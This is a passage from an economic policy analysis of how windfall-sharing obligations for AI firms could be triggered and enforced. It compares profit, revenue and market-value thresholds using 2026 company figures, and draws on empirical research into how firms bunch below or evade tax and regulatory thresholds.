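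Any such trigger also depends on trustworthy statistics. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. Mills suggests using private data as a check on official figures. A contract could name two independent sources and apply the obligation when either one passes the threshold.

Mills argues that adopting the plan now would cost almost nothing because companies pay only in a crisis, an argument similar to the legal one for the Windfall Clause. A crisis trigger is a poor choice by itself if a few firms might grow enormously rich while most people kept their jobs. It would work better added to a profit trigger, which alone can leave displaced workers waiting for years. A firm could normally owe a share of its profit, but owe a share of its revenue, payable in stock, whenever employment fell below a fixed level.

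### Expert panels

A contract can also leave the decision to experts. Microsoft and OpenAI chose this method to determine whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the answer.

Their earlier test was partly financial. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most its earliest investors could receive. Profit can be measured, but this test concerned profit the systems could generate, so the companies would have had to agree on a forecast.

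Under the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*, reports that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not the panel verified AGI. These dates limit how much depends on the panel, because a refusal to verify AGI could extend Microsoft's research rights by only a few years.

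OpenAI gained from an early decision and Microsoft from a late one, and each had the money and knowledge to object to a biased panel. Under a windfall-sharing obligation, by contrast, the firm would gain billions from a favourable decision, while the recipients might be millions of people with no organisation and no access to the firm's systems. Most people who understand the technology well enough to serve on the panel may have worked for an AI company or own shares in one. A scheme would need to pay for experts on the recipients' side and let an outside body, such as a court, appoint the panel.

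AGI is also a doubtful trigger for windfall sharing. If several firms reach it together and compete on price, they may all earn little, while a firm with less capable systems and no competitors could earn a fortune. A panel is more useful for narrower questions that leave less room for opinion, such as whether a firm has divided its shared costs fairly or how long a government would need to replace it. If the contract also sets a date on which the obligation starts unless the panel finds otherwise, the firm gains nothing by delaying the panel's work.

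## Running the measures on the companies of 2026

Figures for eight companies show how much the choice of measure matters. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC are all very profitable and sell AI or the computing it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic develop leading models but lose money. Walmart represents the very large firms whose main business has little to do with AI.

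### Eight companies in figures

Each cell gives an amount in billions of dollars, with the percentage of gross world product (GWP) in brackets. The percentages use the IMF's October forecast of GWP for 2026, which is just over $128 trillion according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

| Company | Revenue | Net profit | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, four quarters to October 2026 | 362 (0.28%) | 219 (0.17%) | 4,342 (3.4%) |
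| Alphabet, 2025 | 403 (0.31%) | 132 (0.10%) | 3,519 (2.7%) |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 282 (0.22%) | 102 (0.08%) | 2,755 (2.2%) |
| Amazon, 2025 | 717 (0.56%) | 78 (0.06%) | 2,273 (1.8%) |
| TSMC, 2025 | 122 (0.10%) | 55 (0.04%) | 1,497 (1.2%) |
| Walmart, year to January 2026 | 713 (0.56%) | 22 (0.02%) | about 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Anthropic, latest quarter × 4 | 68 (0.05%) | Loss | about 1,700 (1.3%) |
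| OpenAI, 2025 | about 13 (0.01%) | Loss | about 500 (0.4%) |

Most of the American companies' annual figures come from *Most profitable US companies by net income* (2026), a ranking compiled from their filings. Walmart's revenue comes from Fortune's Global 500 (2026). The listed technology companies' market values are as of 27 March 2026 and come from *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Anthropic's market value is from the close of its first day of trading in November, and Walmart's is the level it first reached in February. OpenAI's figures are the least reliable, because its revenue is a rough press estimate and its valuation is more than a year old.

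The table gives net profit, which is easy to compare across these companies. Pre-tax profit, which the Windfall Clause uses, is often about a fifth higher.

Nvidia has grown so fast that its latest quarter brought in more than half the revenue of the whole year to January 2026. Its row in the table therefore adds up the latest four quarters instead of using the last annual report, and one of those quarters has to be estimated. According to Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026), revenue in May to July was 18 percent higher than in the quarter before, which implies about $81.5 billion for February to April. If profit margins in February to April were midway between those of the quarters before and after, Nvidia made an operating profit of about $53.5 billion and a net profit of about $51 billion in that quarter.

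Walmart and Anthropic change rank the most between measures. Walmart is second by revenue, sixth by profit and seventh by market value. Anthropic is seventh by revenue and makes a loss, but is fifth by market value, ahead of TSMC. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon rank in the same order by profit as by market value, so the choice between those two measures matters much less for established technology companies.

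### Which companies each trigger catches

The first trigger comes from the Windfall Clause, which requires a first payment when pre-tax profit passes 0.1 percent of gross world product, now $128 billion. The second is the Sanders bill's threshold of $200 million in AI revenue. The third is a market value of $1 trillion, an arbitrary round number. The fourth requires both revenue above $100 billion and a net profit margin above 10 percent. It is similar to the OECD's Amount A but has a higher revenue threshold.

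| Company | Profit above 0.1% of GWP | AI revenue above $200 million | Market value above $1 trillion | Revenue above $100 billion and margin above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alphabet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No, by $4 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| TSMC | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Walmart | No | Depends on the definition | On the line | No |
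| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Not at its 2025 valuation | No |

Only two of the seven AI companies meet the profit trigger. Both laboratories fall short, as expected, but so do Amazon and TSMC, whose profits are too small. Microsoft narrowly misses the threshold, with a pre-tax profit of $123.6 billion in the year to June 2025.

The $200 million trigger has the opposite fault. It catches all seven companies, but Nvidia's data centre business passes it in about four hours, so it barely distinguishes giants from successful startups. Walmart's result depends on which sales are attributed to AI. The company sells few AI products, but a broad definition might count the advertisements it sells that AI helps to place.

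A trigger on total revenue would not need attribution, but it would catch many ordinary firms. Ten companies in the Global 500 had revenue above $400 billion in 2025. Three were Amazon, Apple and Alphabet. The others were Walmart, Saudi Aramco, two Chinese state companies (an electricity network and an oil producer) and three American health care companies (UnitedHealth, McKesson and CVS). A $400 billion threshold would catch all ten but miss Nvidia and Microsoft. To catch Anthropic at its latest quarterly pace, the threshold would have to be below $68 billion. Of the 41 American companies in the ranking by net income, 23 had more revenue than that, including PepsiCo, Disney and Boeing.

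Adding a margin test helps considerably. Sixteen of the 41 companies had revenue above $100 billion, and a 10 percent margin test removes six of them: Walmart, Costco, Home Depot, General Motors, Exxon and Chevron. The remaining ten are six technology companies, two banks (JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America) and two telephone companies (AT&T and Verizon). Raising the margin to 20 percent removes the telephone companies but also Amazon, whose margin is 10.8 percent. The banks meet both thresholds, so the rule would need to exempt them, as Amount A does.

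Of the four triggers, only market value applies to Anthropic without also applying to far smaller AI firms. It would also apply to OpenAI if OpenAI's value has doubled since October 2025.

### What Nvidia would owe

Nvidia's pre-tax profit for the four quarters was probably about $261 billion, assuming that taxes took 16 percent. Under the Windfall Clause brackets, it would owe nothing on the first $128 billion and 1 percent of the remaining $133 billion, or $1.33 billion, which is about 0.5 percent of its profit. In the latest quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases.

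The sum is small because the 20 percent rate starts at 1 percent of GWP, or $1.28 trillion, about five times Nvidia's profit. That threshold is more than a third of the $3.39 trillion that the 500 companies in Fortune's list earned together in 2025.

### How near Nvidia is to a higher threshold

*The Intelligence Dividend* (Valenti, 2026) proposes a public fund that would pay every citizen an equal dividend. One of the fund's two sources of money would be a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour of electricity, which operators of AI data centres larger than 25 megawatts would start paying immediately. At $2 per megawatt-hour, a large campus in Abilene, Texas, would pay $18–20 million a year. OpenAI rents computing there from Oracle, but the campus operator would pay the fee, so a change of tenant would not affect the fee.

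The larger payments would come from profit. A firm would owe 1 percent of its annual profit between 0.25 and 0.5 percent of GWP, 10 percent of profit between 0.5 and 1 percent, and 25 percent of profit above 1 percent. This schedule starts at a higher profit level than the Windfall Clause but soon requires larger payments. With GWP at $128 trillion, a firm earning $1 trillion would owe about $39 billion, compared with $8.7 billion under the Windfall Clause. Both schemes count total profit, so nobody has to decide how much of it comes from AI.

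Valenti puts the first threshold at about $275 billion and argues that no company comes close, since even the record earners make only about $100 billion a year. But that is 0.25 percent of a GWP of $110 trillion, slightly below the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) figure for 2024. At the 2026 forecast, the threshold would be $320 billion. The table compares Nvidia's profit with both amounts.

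| Nvidia's profit | Amount | Share of $275 billion | Share of $320 billion | Owed under the Windfall Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating, four quarters | $239 billion | 87% | 75% | $1.11 billion |
| Pre-tax (estimated), four quarters | $261 billion | 95% | 81% | $1.33 billion |
| Net, four quarters | $219 billion | 80% | 68% | $0.91 billion |
| Operating, latest quarter × 4 | $310 billion | 113% | 97% | $1.82 billion |
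| Pre-tax (estimated), latest quarter × 4 | $311 billion | 113% | 97% | $1.83 billion |
| Net, latest quarter × 4 | $261 billion | 95% | 82% | $1.33 billion |

Nvidia has not crossed the threshold over a full year on any definition. Its operating profit for February to April is an estimate, but the other three quarters add up to $185.5 billion, so the total would have been only $267 billion even if all revenue in the estimated quarter had been profit. At the latest quarter's pace, annual operating and pre-tax profit would be above $275 billion but slightly below $320 billion. The pre-tax estimate is too rough to show whether it is really below $320 billion, since it would pass that level if taxes took more than 18.4 percent.

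The claim that no company is near the threshold is wrong, though, because even the lowest figure in the table is two-thirds of the threshold. The claim was already doubtful when Valenti published it in July. Alphabet, Nvidia and Apple had each reported an annual net profit above $110 billion, and Nvidia's operating profit in the spring was running at an annual rate of about $214 billion. In a forum post inviting criticism, Valenti admits being unsure about the numbers.

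Nvidia may cross the threshold soon. It expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At the latest operating margin, that would produce $87 billion in operating profit and bring the total for the fiscal year to about $282 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $348 billion, above the $330 billion threshold implied by the IMF's April forecast of GWP for 2027. But chip sales depend on how much a few customers decide to invest, so multiplying a record quarter by four could give far too high a figure.

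Valenti also expects that a firm crossing the threshold would be evidence that transformative AI had arrived. Saudi Aramco crossed it in 2022 by selling oil, if profit is measured before tax. It earned about $305 billion before tax that year, when 0.25 percent of GWP was $257 billion. Taxes took roughly half, leaving a net profit of $161 billion, which was below the threshold. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel this year, close to the 2022 average. A repeat of Aramco's 2022 pre-tax profit would now be 0.24 percent of GWP, just below the threshold.

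A scheme that counts total profit does not distinguish an oil boom from an AI boom. Nvidia's profit is better evidence about AI because data centres provide 93 percent of its revenue. But that profit mainly reflects how much other companies spend on AI, and some of them are still losing money on it.

The exact date a firm crosses the threshold makes little difference to how much it owes. With a threshold of $320 billion, a firm earning $348 billion would owe Valenti's fund $280 million.

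### Changing the year and the threshold

Changing the threshold does not stop a profit measure from missing the laboratories. Anthropic's operating results for the second and third quarters of 2026 add up to a profit of about $0.4 billion, far below even a $10 billion threshold. Any revenue threshold low enough to catch Alphabet or Nvidia also catches Walmart, which sells more than every AI company in the first table except Amazon, and only slightly less than Amazon.

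Other results depend on the year. Nvidia's operating profit was $81.5 billion in the year to January 2025 and $130.4 billion in the following year, according to Fortune (2026). Using GWP for 2024 and 2025, Nvidia would have owed nothing under the Windfall Clause for the first year and about $122 million for the second. It would have passed a market-value threshold of $1 trillion in mid-2023, more than two years before its first Windfall Clause payment.

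Microsoft's result depends on which year's GWP is used, because its financial year covers half of 2024 and half of 2025. Its pre-tax profit of $123.6 billion is below 0.1 percent of 2026 GWP, but the company would owe $54 million using the 2025 figure and $120 million using the 2024 figure. The method of converting currencies matters even more. At purchasing-power parity, the IMF's April forecast for 2026 GWP is $222.8 trillion, which raises the first threshold to $223 billion. Alphabet would then owe nothing, and Nvidia would owe something on its operating or pre-tax profit but not on its net profit.

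O'Keefe and colleagues put 1 percent of GWP in 2018 at nearly eight times the profit of Saudi Aramco, using the company's net profit of about $111 billion. The clause uses pre-tax profit, which for Aramco was more than $200 billion, so the ratio under the clause's definition was about four.

For market value, the choice of threshold determines how stable the list is. The Japanese ministry's rankings include six technology companies worth more than $1 trillion in March 2025 and eight a year later, after Broadcom and TSMC passed that value. At $500 billion, the 2026 list would also include Samsung, Tencent, Visa and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. At $2 trillion, the list was the same in both years (Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon), because no other technology company was worth more than $1.6 trillion. That changed in November, when Anthropic rose above $2 trillion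 and fell back below it on its first day of trading.

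## How firms respond to thresholds

Microsoft's pre-tax profit fell about $4 billion short of the Windfall Clause's first threshold, and there is no reason to suspect that the company arranged this. Had it earned $129 billion, it would have owed only $10 million. If the clause instead required firms to pay a tenth of their entire profit once it passed the same threshold, Microsoft would have owed $12.9 billion, and a near miss would look much more suspicious.

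### The arithmetic of notches and kinks

Suppose a firm owes a share t₀ of its whole profit up to a threshold z\*, and a larger share t₁ of its whole profit above it. The firm keeps more above the threshold than exactly at it only if its profit z satisfies

z(1 − t₁) > z\*(1 − t₀).

Under the notch described earlier, a firm that earns more than $50 billion owes a tenth of its whole profit. The firm gains from crossing the threshold only if its profit exceeds $55.6 billion. At $53 billion it keeps $47.7 billion, which is $2.3 billion less than it would keep if it earned exactly $50 billion. Economists call the range between $50 billion and $55.6 billion the dominated region, because no owner should want to be in it. Growth also takes effort and risk, so some firms that could have earned a little more than $55.6 billion will stop at $50 billion too.

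At a kink, earning more never leaves a firm with less. If the 10 percent applies only to profit above $50 billion, a firm past that threshold keeps $900 million of each additional $1 billion it earns. It will drop a few projects that were barely worth doing, but it has no reason to avoid the threshold.

A notch in shares works the same way. If a firm must give up a fraction s of its equity when it crosses the threshold, its owners gain only if its value rises by a factor of more than 1/(1 − s). The value must rise by more than about 5.3 percent for a 5 percent stake, and more than double under the Sanders bill, which takes half. For example, if a firm worth $4 billion with $199 million of AI revenue crosses the $200 million threshold, its owners come out ahead only if the firm is then worth more than $8 billion.

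This calculation assumes that the firm would still be worth $4 billion if it stayed below the threshold forever. But a price of 20 times revenue usually reflects expected growth. With revenue stuck at $199 million, a profit margin of 40 percent and investors who require 8 percent a year, the firm would be worth only about $1 billion. Its owners would rather cross the threshold and keep half of a growing $4 billion company. Firms that could grow very large would therefore cross, and those that stop at $199 million would mostly have modest prospects, such as a firm that could raise its revenue and value by a quarter at most.

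### What firms did at real thresholds

The best evidence on notches comes from Pakistan, where each income tax bracket used to apply its own rate to a person's whole income. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, examined the records of everyone who filed a personal return between 2006 and 2008. Self-employed people bunched sharply just below every notch, and fewer than expected had incomes just above it. Wage earners did the same on a smaller scale. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks instead. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and the new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching.

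Kleven and Waseem estimate that about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed in the dominated regions, where people would have gained by earning less, did not respond. These people tended to be less experienced at filing returns and less sophisticated as taxpayers. Kleven and Waseem calculate that without this inertia, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed.

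A kink can also produce bunching if the measured figure is easy to change. Pakistani companies clustered at a profit margin of 1.43 percent, where the turnover tax replaced the profit tax. Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* reports that the cluster disappeared in 2008, when the government suspended the turnover tax, and reappeared at the same margin when the tax returned in 2009. When the turnover tax rate doubled in 2010, the cluster moved to 2.86 percent. The companies could evidently adjust their reported costs to suit the rule in force.

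Firms can stay below a threshold by actually shrinking, which wastes output, or by reporting falsely small figures, which cheats the recipients. In France, a firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties, and official tax data show a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) compared the actual sizes of French firms from 1995 to 2007 with the normal smooth pattern of firm sizes. They concluded that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour, kept productive firms too small and reduced demand for workers. They put the loss at 3.4 percent of GDP because French wages do not adjust freely, compared with 1.3 percent if wages were fully flexible.

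But employers supply the staff numbers in those tax data. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated each firm's size from social security records, which list every employee and help determine their pensions. In those records, the spike at 49 disappeared. Many firms had grown past 50 but avoided the duties by declaring fewer staff, for which they faced no substantial penalty. Comparisons of firms on either side of the threshold also suggested that it had little effect on growth. Since Garicano and colleagues inferred the cost from the distribution of declared sizes, their estimate is probably much too high.

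*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) describes a way to tell shrinking from misreporting within a single set of accounts. In Spain, a special tax unit with more auditors per taxpayer monitors firms with revenue above €6 million. Tax rates are the same above and below that threshold, but firms near it reported €94,000 less revenue on average, and those that bunched below it cut their reported revenue by 4.6 to 8.7 percent.

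Firms just below the line reported using less labour but more material per euro of sales than firms just above it. If they had really held back production, they would have been unusually productive and used less of both. The pattern fits firms that exaggerate their purchases and hide part of their payroll and sales. Revenue is harder to hide than profit, but medium-sized firms in a rich country still hid some of it to avoid closer inspection, which limits the case for using revenue as a trigger.

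Costa Rica's corporate tax is the nearest thing to a windfall-sharing rule with a revenue trigger and a profit base. A firm pays 10 percent of its whole profit if its revenue is below a first threshold, 20 percent if it is between the first and a second, and 30 percent if it is above the second. Both thresholds are very low, about $150,000 and $300,000 in 2014. Bachas and Soto (2016), in *Not(ch) Your Average Tax System*, found that firms facing a higher rate lowered their revenue slightly but raised their reported costs considerably, which accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the fall in profits.

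At the first threshold, the estimated elasticity of profit was 5, meaning reported profit fell by about 5 percent for each 1 percent cut in the share a firm keeps. Raising the tax rate from 10 to 20 percent cuts that share from 90 to 80 percent, and would reduce reported profit by nearly half. Staff numbers and wage bills showed no matching drop at the thresholds, so Bachas and Soto attribute the response to evasion. If evasion explains the whole response, firms facing the 30 percent rate hid about 70 percent of their profits. For a drafter who combines a revenue trigger with a profit base, a shrinking base is therefore a greater risk than firms staying below the trigger.

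Multinational companies with revenue above €750 million are much closer in size to the firms relevant here. Since 2016 they have had to report their activities in each country to European tax authorities. Preparing the report costs little, but Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country‐by‐Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, found that the requirement raised the affected companies' effective tax rates by 1 to 2 percentage points. For a company at the threshold with a 10 percent margin, that means €0.75 million to €1.5 million in additional tax a year.

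Hugger (2019) tested whether companies keep revenue below this line to avoid the report. Some do, but they sit in a narrow band just under it, as one would expect when the gain is so small. Olbert and De Simone (2022), in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure*, found that companies that had to report spent more on capital and labour in Europe, especially in countries with favourable tax regimes. One plausible reason is that profits booked in a low-tax country look less suspicious if the company also has staff and buildings there.

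### From thousands of firms to a handful

These studies work because thousands of firms are near each threshold, so an excess of firms on one side is visible. Eight or ten large AI companies are too few to show such a pattern. If a company reported $79 billion of revenue under an $80 billion threshold, a drafter could not tell from the figures whether it had deliberately stayed below the threshold, and would have to rely on auditors and documents.

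The inertia in Pakistan will not carry over to a giant company, whose tax department would notice a dominated region at once. Such a company would respond to a notch almost as strongly as theory predicts. Outright evasion on the Costa Rican scale will not carry over either, because auditors check a listed company's accounts and its executives can go to prison for falsifying them. The preference for changing costs rather than revenue probably will carry over, since a large company can change its costs lawfully, for instance by bringing research forward.

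A firm's incentive to stay below the threshold also depends on how fast it is growing. A firm whose profit doubles every year passes through the dominated region between $50 billion and $55.6 billion in about eight weeks. It might postpone some sales for a year, but it would be unlikely to stop growing. A mature company whose profit rises by 3 percent a year would need more than three years to pass through the same region, so it has much more reason to wait below the threshold.

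### Splitting, selling and moving

A company this large can also restructure itself, which few of the small firms in these studies could do. The table lists its main options, with a safeguard against each and the drawbacks of that safeguard.

| Response | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just below a notch | Marginal brackets | Little money from firms that have only just crossed |
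| Moving sales or costs between years | Multi-year averages | A later start for fast-growing firms |
| Splitting into several companies | Group aggregation, including former subsidiaries | Holds companies to the old total even after a genuine break-up |
| Selling a unit before it pays off | Exit rule: the buyer takes on the obligation | Lower prices and fewer sales |
| Moving to another country | Exit rule: a charge on departure | Disputed valuations, and a reason to found companies elsewhere |
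| Overpaying owners for assets | Payment in equity, so that recipients can sue as shareholders | Recipients wait for cash and share the risk |
| Denying in court that the promise binds | Small early payments | Paperwork for firms that may never earn a windfall |

Marginal brackets solve the problem of the notch, but they give firms a reason to split. Under the Windfall Clause schedule, a firm that earns 2 percent of gross world product (GWP) owes about $268 billion at the 2026 GWP figure. Two firms that each earn 1 percent owe $23 billion between them, because the low brackets apply to each firm separately. Counting consolidated profit stops a firm from reducing what it owes by splitting within one group, but the firm can still do so through a spin-off, in which it gives its shareholders the shares of a new, separate company. The same people own both companies, but neither company controls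 the other.

Whether a contract should count spun-off companies together for, say, ten years depends on its purpose. If the aim is to raise money, a split should not change the amount owed, because the owners' gains are as large as before. If the aim is to limit power, two companies that really compete are an improvement, and the lower bill is a reasonable reward. In Costa Rica, ownership records showed only very modest signs of firms dividing to stay below the thresholds. Dividing would be even harder for an AI laboratory, because both halves would want the same models, researchers and chips.

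Selling the valuable part of the business is a more serious threat, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it would not help the owners. Suppose a firm's AI assets are worth $3 trillion and the clause will take two-thirds of the profit from them. If the firm sells them to a company that never signed, the sale price also counts as profit and the clause takes two-thirds of it, so the owners lose by accepting anything less than $3 trillion.

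That holds only if the sale and the later profits face the same rate, and they may not if the sale happens before the technology has proved itself. For example, a unit might have a 10 percent chance of earning $5 trillion in one year and a 90 percent chance of earning nothing, inside a firm with no other profits. If the firm keeps the unit, it has a 10 percent chance of owing about $756 billion, an average of $76 billion. If it sells the unit for its average value of $500 billion, it owes 1 percent of the amount above $128 billion, or $3.7 billion. Ignoring the delay between the sale and any later profits, the owners end up with $496 billion instead of an average of $424 billion. The sale price falls below the 20 percent bracket because it averages the windfall with the much more likely outcome of no profit.

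The owners can keep the windfall if their company exchanges the unit for shares in the buyer and passes those shares on to them. An obligation that follows the unit to its new owner would stop this, but English courts are reluctant to disturb the rights of a buyer who acted in good faith. Publishing the promise widely would make it harder for a buyer to claim not to have known about it. A trigger based on market value is less vulnerable to early sales, since the unit's $500 billion would already have counted towards the seller's value.

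Moving abroad does not release a company from a contract, although it can make a judgment harder to collect, and the contract can restrict where the company is based. A statute needs additional rules to bind a company that leaves. American tax law already treats some foreign companies as American if they have taken over an American company whose former owners hold at least 80 percent of the combined firm. A departure charge would also collect the public's share when the company leaves. But if the company has not yet earned a windfall, someone must estimate what that share is worth, and paying it in cash could ruin a company that never earns one. Taking the share as a stake in the company avoids both the estimate and the cash payment.

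A closely held firm can also lower its profit, without changing its revenue, by buying things from its owners at hugely inflated prices. If it pays $50 billion for a licence worth $1 billion, the owners receive an extra $49 billion that looks like a business cost. Dividends would not work because they do not lower profit, and O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company may lawfully pay them only from what is left after its debts, including what it owes under the clause. Bad faith would be obvious in a single overpriced deal worth a noticeable fraction of GWP but harder to prove across a hundred smaller ones, so a contract should require an independent valuation of any large purchase from a major shareholder.

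Averaging revenue over several years limits what a firm can gain by shifting revenue between years. Suppose a firm has $81 billion of revenue every year under an $80 billion threshold. By delaying $2 billion of December deliveries until January, it reports $79 billion and owes nothing that year. A three-year average would still be $80.3 billion. Requiring several consecutive years above the threshold is a weaker safeguard. The European Union now requires large multinationals to publish a country-by-country report. According to Mondaq's *An overview of the EU public country by country reporting rules*, the duty starts when revenue has exceeded €750 million in each of the last two years. A company that alternated between €740 million and €800 million would never have to report, although its average revenue is €770 million. Once the duty applies, it ends only after two consecutive years below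 the threshold.

Firms may try to avoid even a small first payment. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* finds that South African people and firms appear to treat the point where they first owe any tax as a notch, although it is only a kink. This may be because the first payment brings forms, advisers and attention from the authorities, or because people misunderstand the rule. Under the Windfall Clause, a first payment of $10 million would also make headlines and confirm that the firm accepts the obligation. A drafter could remove this threshold by having every signatory file accounts and pay a token sum, perhaps $1,000, from the first year.

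### A trillion-dollar reason to litigate

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that it would be extremely hard to write a clause that could withstand a firm's efforts to escape it. A firm with $11 trillion of annual profit might rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid a single year's payment, while the people writing the clause years earlier might have $10 million. Leike doubted that courts had ever handled a case in which one side outspent the other by a million to one. In one English libel case, McDonald's spent several million pounds against two campaigners who had about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, though the judge upheld some of their claims.

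The $10 trillion suits Bostrom's original ceiling of $1 trillion. Under the Windfall Clause schedule, a firm with $11 trillion in profit would owe just under $2 trillion at 2026 gross world product, which is 200,000 times the drafting budget.

O'Keefe was not persuaded, partly because governments and other companies would have grown richer too, and some might help to enforce the clause. O'Keefe would also name one or a few recipients, since millions of individual claimants would struggle to organise a lawsuit. The firm would have to pay the recipients' legal fees and accept conditions like those lenders impose, such as regular accounts and limits on where it may be based. O'Keefe would prefer to turn the promise into a security, a financial claim that is easier to enforce. The 2020 report adds that the recipients could have access to any AI that would give the firm an advantage in court.

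Each extra dollar spent on a lawsuit also helps less, because there are only so many documents to read and good arguments to make. Recipients with a claim to $2 trillion could find lawyers willing to work for a share of it. Leike's own example, the American tobacco settlement, supports this. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' lawyers earned more than $8 billion because their fees depended on the result.

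The remaining part of Leike's objection concerns the text. The firm can search for a loophole for years, and the recipients cannot close it afterward, even if they hire better lawyers. The firm can also lobby the government. Two concessions cut the American minimum tax's projected revenue by $91 billion before the tax took effect, and lobbying for them cost far less than that. A contract is less exposed to lobbying than a statute, though a legislature could still override it.

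### What a court could order

Even a firm that loses in court may gain from breaking its promise. If it owes an amount D, expects a court to make it pay with probability q, and would spend L on the case, then breach is cheaper whenever

L < (1 − q)D.

A firm that owes $100 billion and expects a 90 percent chance of losing in court saves $10 billion on average by refusing to pay, before legal costs. To remove that incentive, the court would have to award at least $111 billion, which is the debt divided by the chance of losing. This is difficult to arrange by contract because English courts will not enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. A statute can impose such a penalty, but it has to be large enough to deter. The Sanders bill's penalty raises the public stake from 50 to about 60 percent, so a company that hands over nothing gains on average unless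 its chance of being caught is above 83 percent.

Supporters and critics of the clause have also debated how an English court would value the loss. One fear was that the court would use the promise's value on the day of signing, when it was worth very little. The reply was that, under a rule from 1854, English courts compensate losses that both sides had in mind when they made the contract, and parties who sign a clause about windfall profits plainly have the loss of those profits in mind. This argument applies once the firm has earned the money and refuses to share it.

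Suing for damages works much less well if the firm breaks its promise before any windfall arrives, for instance by selling its most promising unit. The recipients must then show that they lost a real chance of a windfall, because courts award nothing for remote or speculative chances. The firm has most of the evidence and an incentive to understate its own prospects. If the true chance of a windfall was 30 percent and the judge puts it at 1 percent, the recipients get a thirtieth of what they lost.

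The parties could write into the contract that a windfall is a realistic prospect. But this would undercut O'Keefe and colleagues' argument that directors may sign, which depends on the windfall being remote. A court might also treat the clause as a disguised penalty and refuse to enforce it. Letting a panel of experts set the damages is safer, since courts seldom overturn such decisions. The firm will want sceptics on the panel, though.

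A better remedy would be a court order to carry out the promise. English courts rarely give one if money would be adequate compensation, and will not give one to a recipient who offered nothing in return. The recipients should therefore give something in exchange, and the firm should promise shares of a special class that nobody can buy on the market, because courts are more willing to order a firm to deliver shares they regard as unique.

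Recipients are safer still if they hold shares or convertible bonds from the day of signing. However, O'Keefe and colleagues would let signatories issue new preferred shares with a stronger claim on windfall profits than the recipients have, so that the firms stay attractive to investors. The terms would need to limit these shares, because otherwise a firm could issue them cheaply to its existing owners and leave the recipients with almost nothing.

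### Rules against avoidance in general

Drafters cannot list every trick in advance, so many tax systems add a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities ignore an arrangement whose main point is to escape tax. Britain's rule, introduced in 2013, applies if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. Before applying it, the tax authority must ask an independent panel for its opinion. An American law of 2010 uses a two-part test instead. Where the test applies, a transaction counts for tax purposes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and has a substantial purpose apart from tax. If the transaction fails, the taxpayer can face a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if they did not disclose it.

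Such a rule would probably defeat the $50 billion licence and a sale to a company set up for the purpose. It would do little about a firm that really does spend its profit on research or split in two, because those steps change the business. It would also create uncertainty for honest firms, which cannot always know how an official will later judge a merger or sale. Advance rulings reduce that uncertainty but take time.

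The equivalent in a private contract is a duty to perform it in good faith. American law implies this duty in every contract. English law generally does not, so a contract governed by English law would have to state it, preferably with examples of breaches, such as early sales and overpriced purchases from owners.

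## Firms already above the threshold

A promise to share a windfall costs a firm very little while the windfall is unlikely. A firm whose profit has already passed the threshold would have to start paying immediately, so it has good reason not to sign. This hardly mattered for the Windfall Clause in 2020, when O'Keefe and colleagues found that only Saudi Aramco, a state-owned oil company, earned more than 0.1 percent of gross world product (GWP). By 2026 other companies did too, including Nvidia and Alphabet.

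Aramco also illustrates a fairness problem. It would have owed at least $1.1 billion on its 2018 pre-tax profit of more than $200 billion, although that profit came from oil. Alphabet could similarly object that much of its income comes from search advertising. But exempting such gains would give the largest companies an advantage over newcomers.

### Why likely winners stay out

At its recent profit, Nvidia would owe about $1.33 billion a year under the Windfall Clause. Paying that sum every year forever, starting a year from now, has a present value of $13.3 billion at a 10 percent discount rate. That is about 20 times the $649 million O'Keefe and colleagues calculated for a firm with a 1 percent chance of a windfall, but only 0.3 percent of Nvidia's market value. The 20 percent bracket is a bigger deterrent. It starts at about five times Nvidia's present profit, but the company's directors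 can't treat it as remote because operating profit nearly tripled in under two years.

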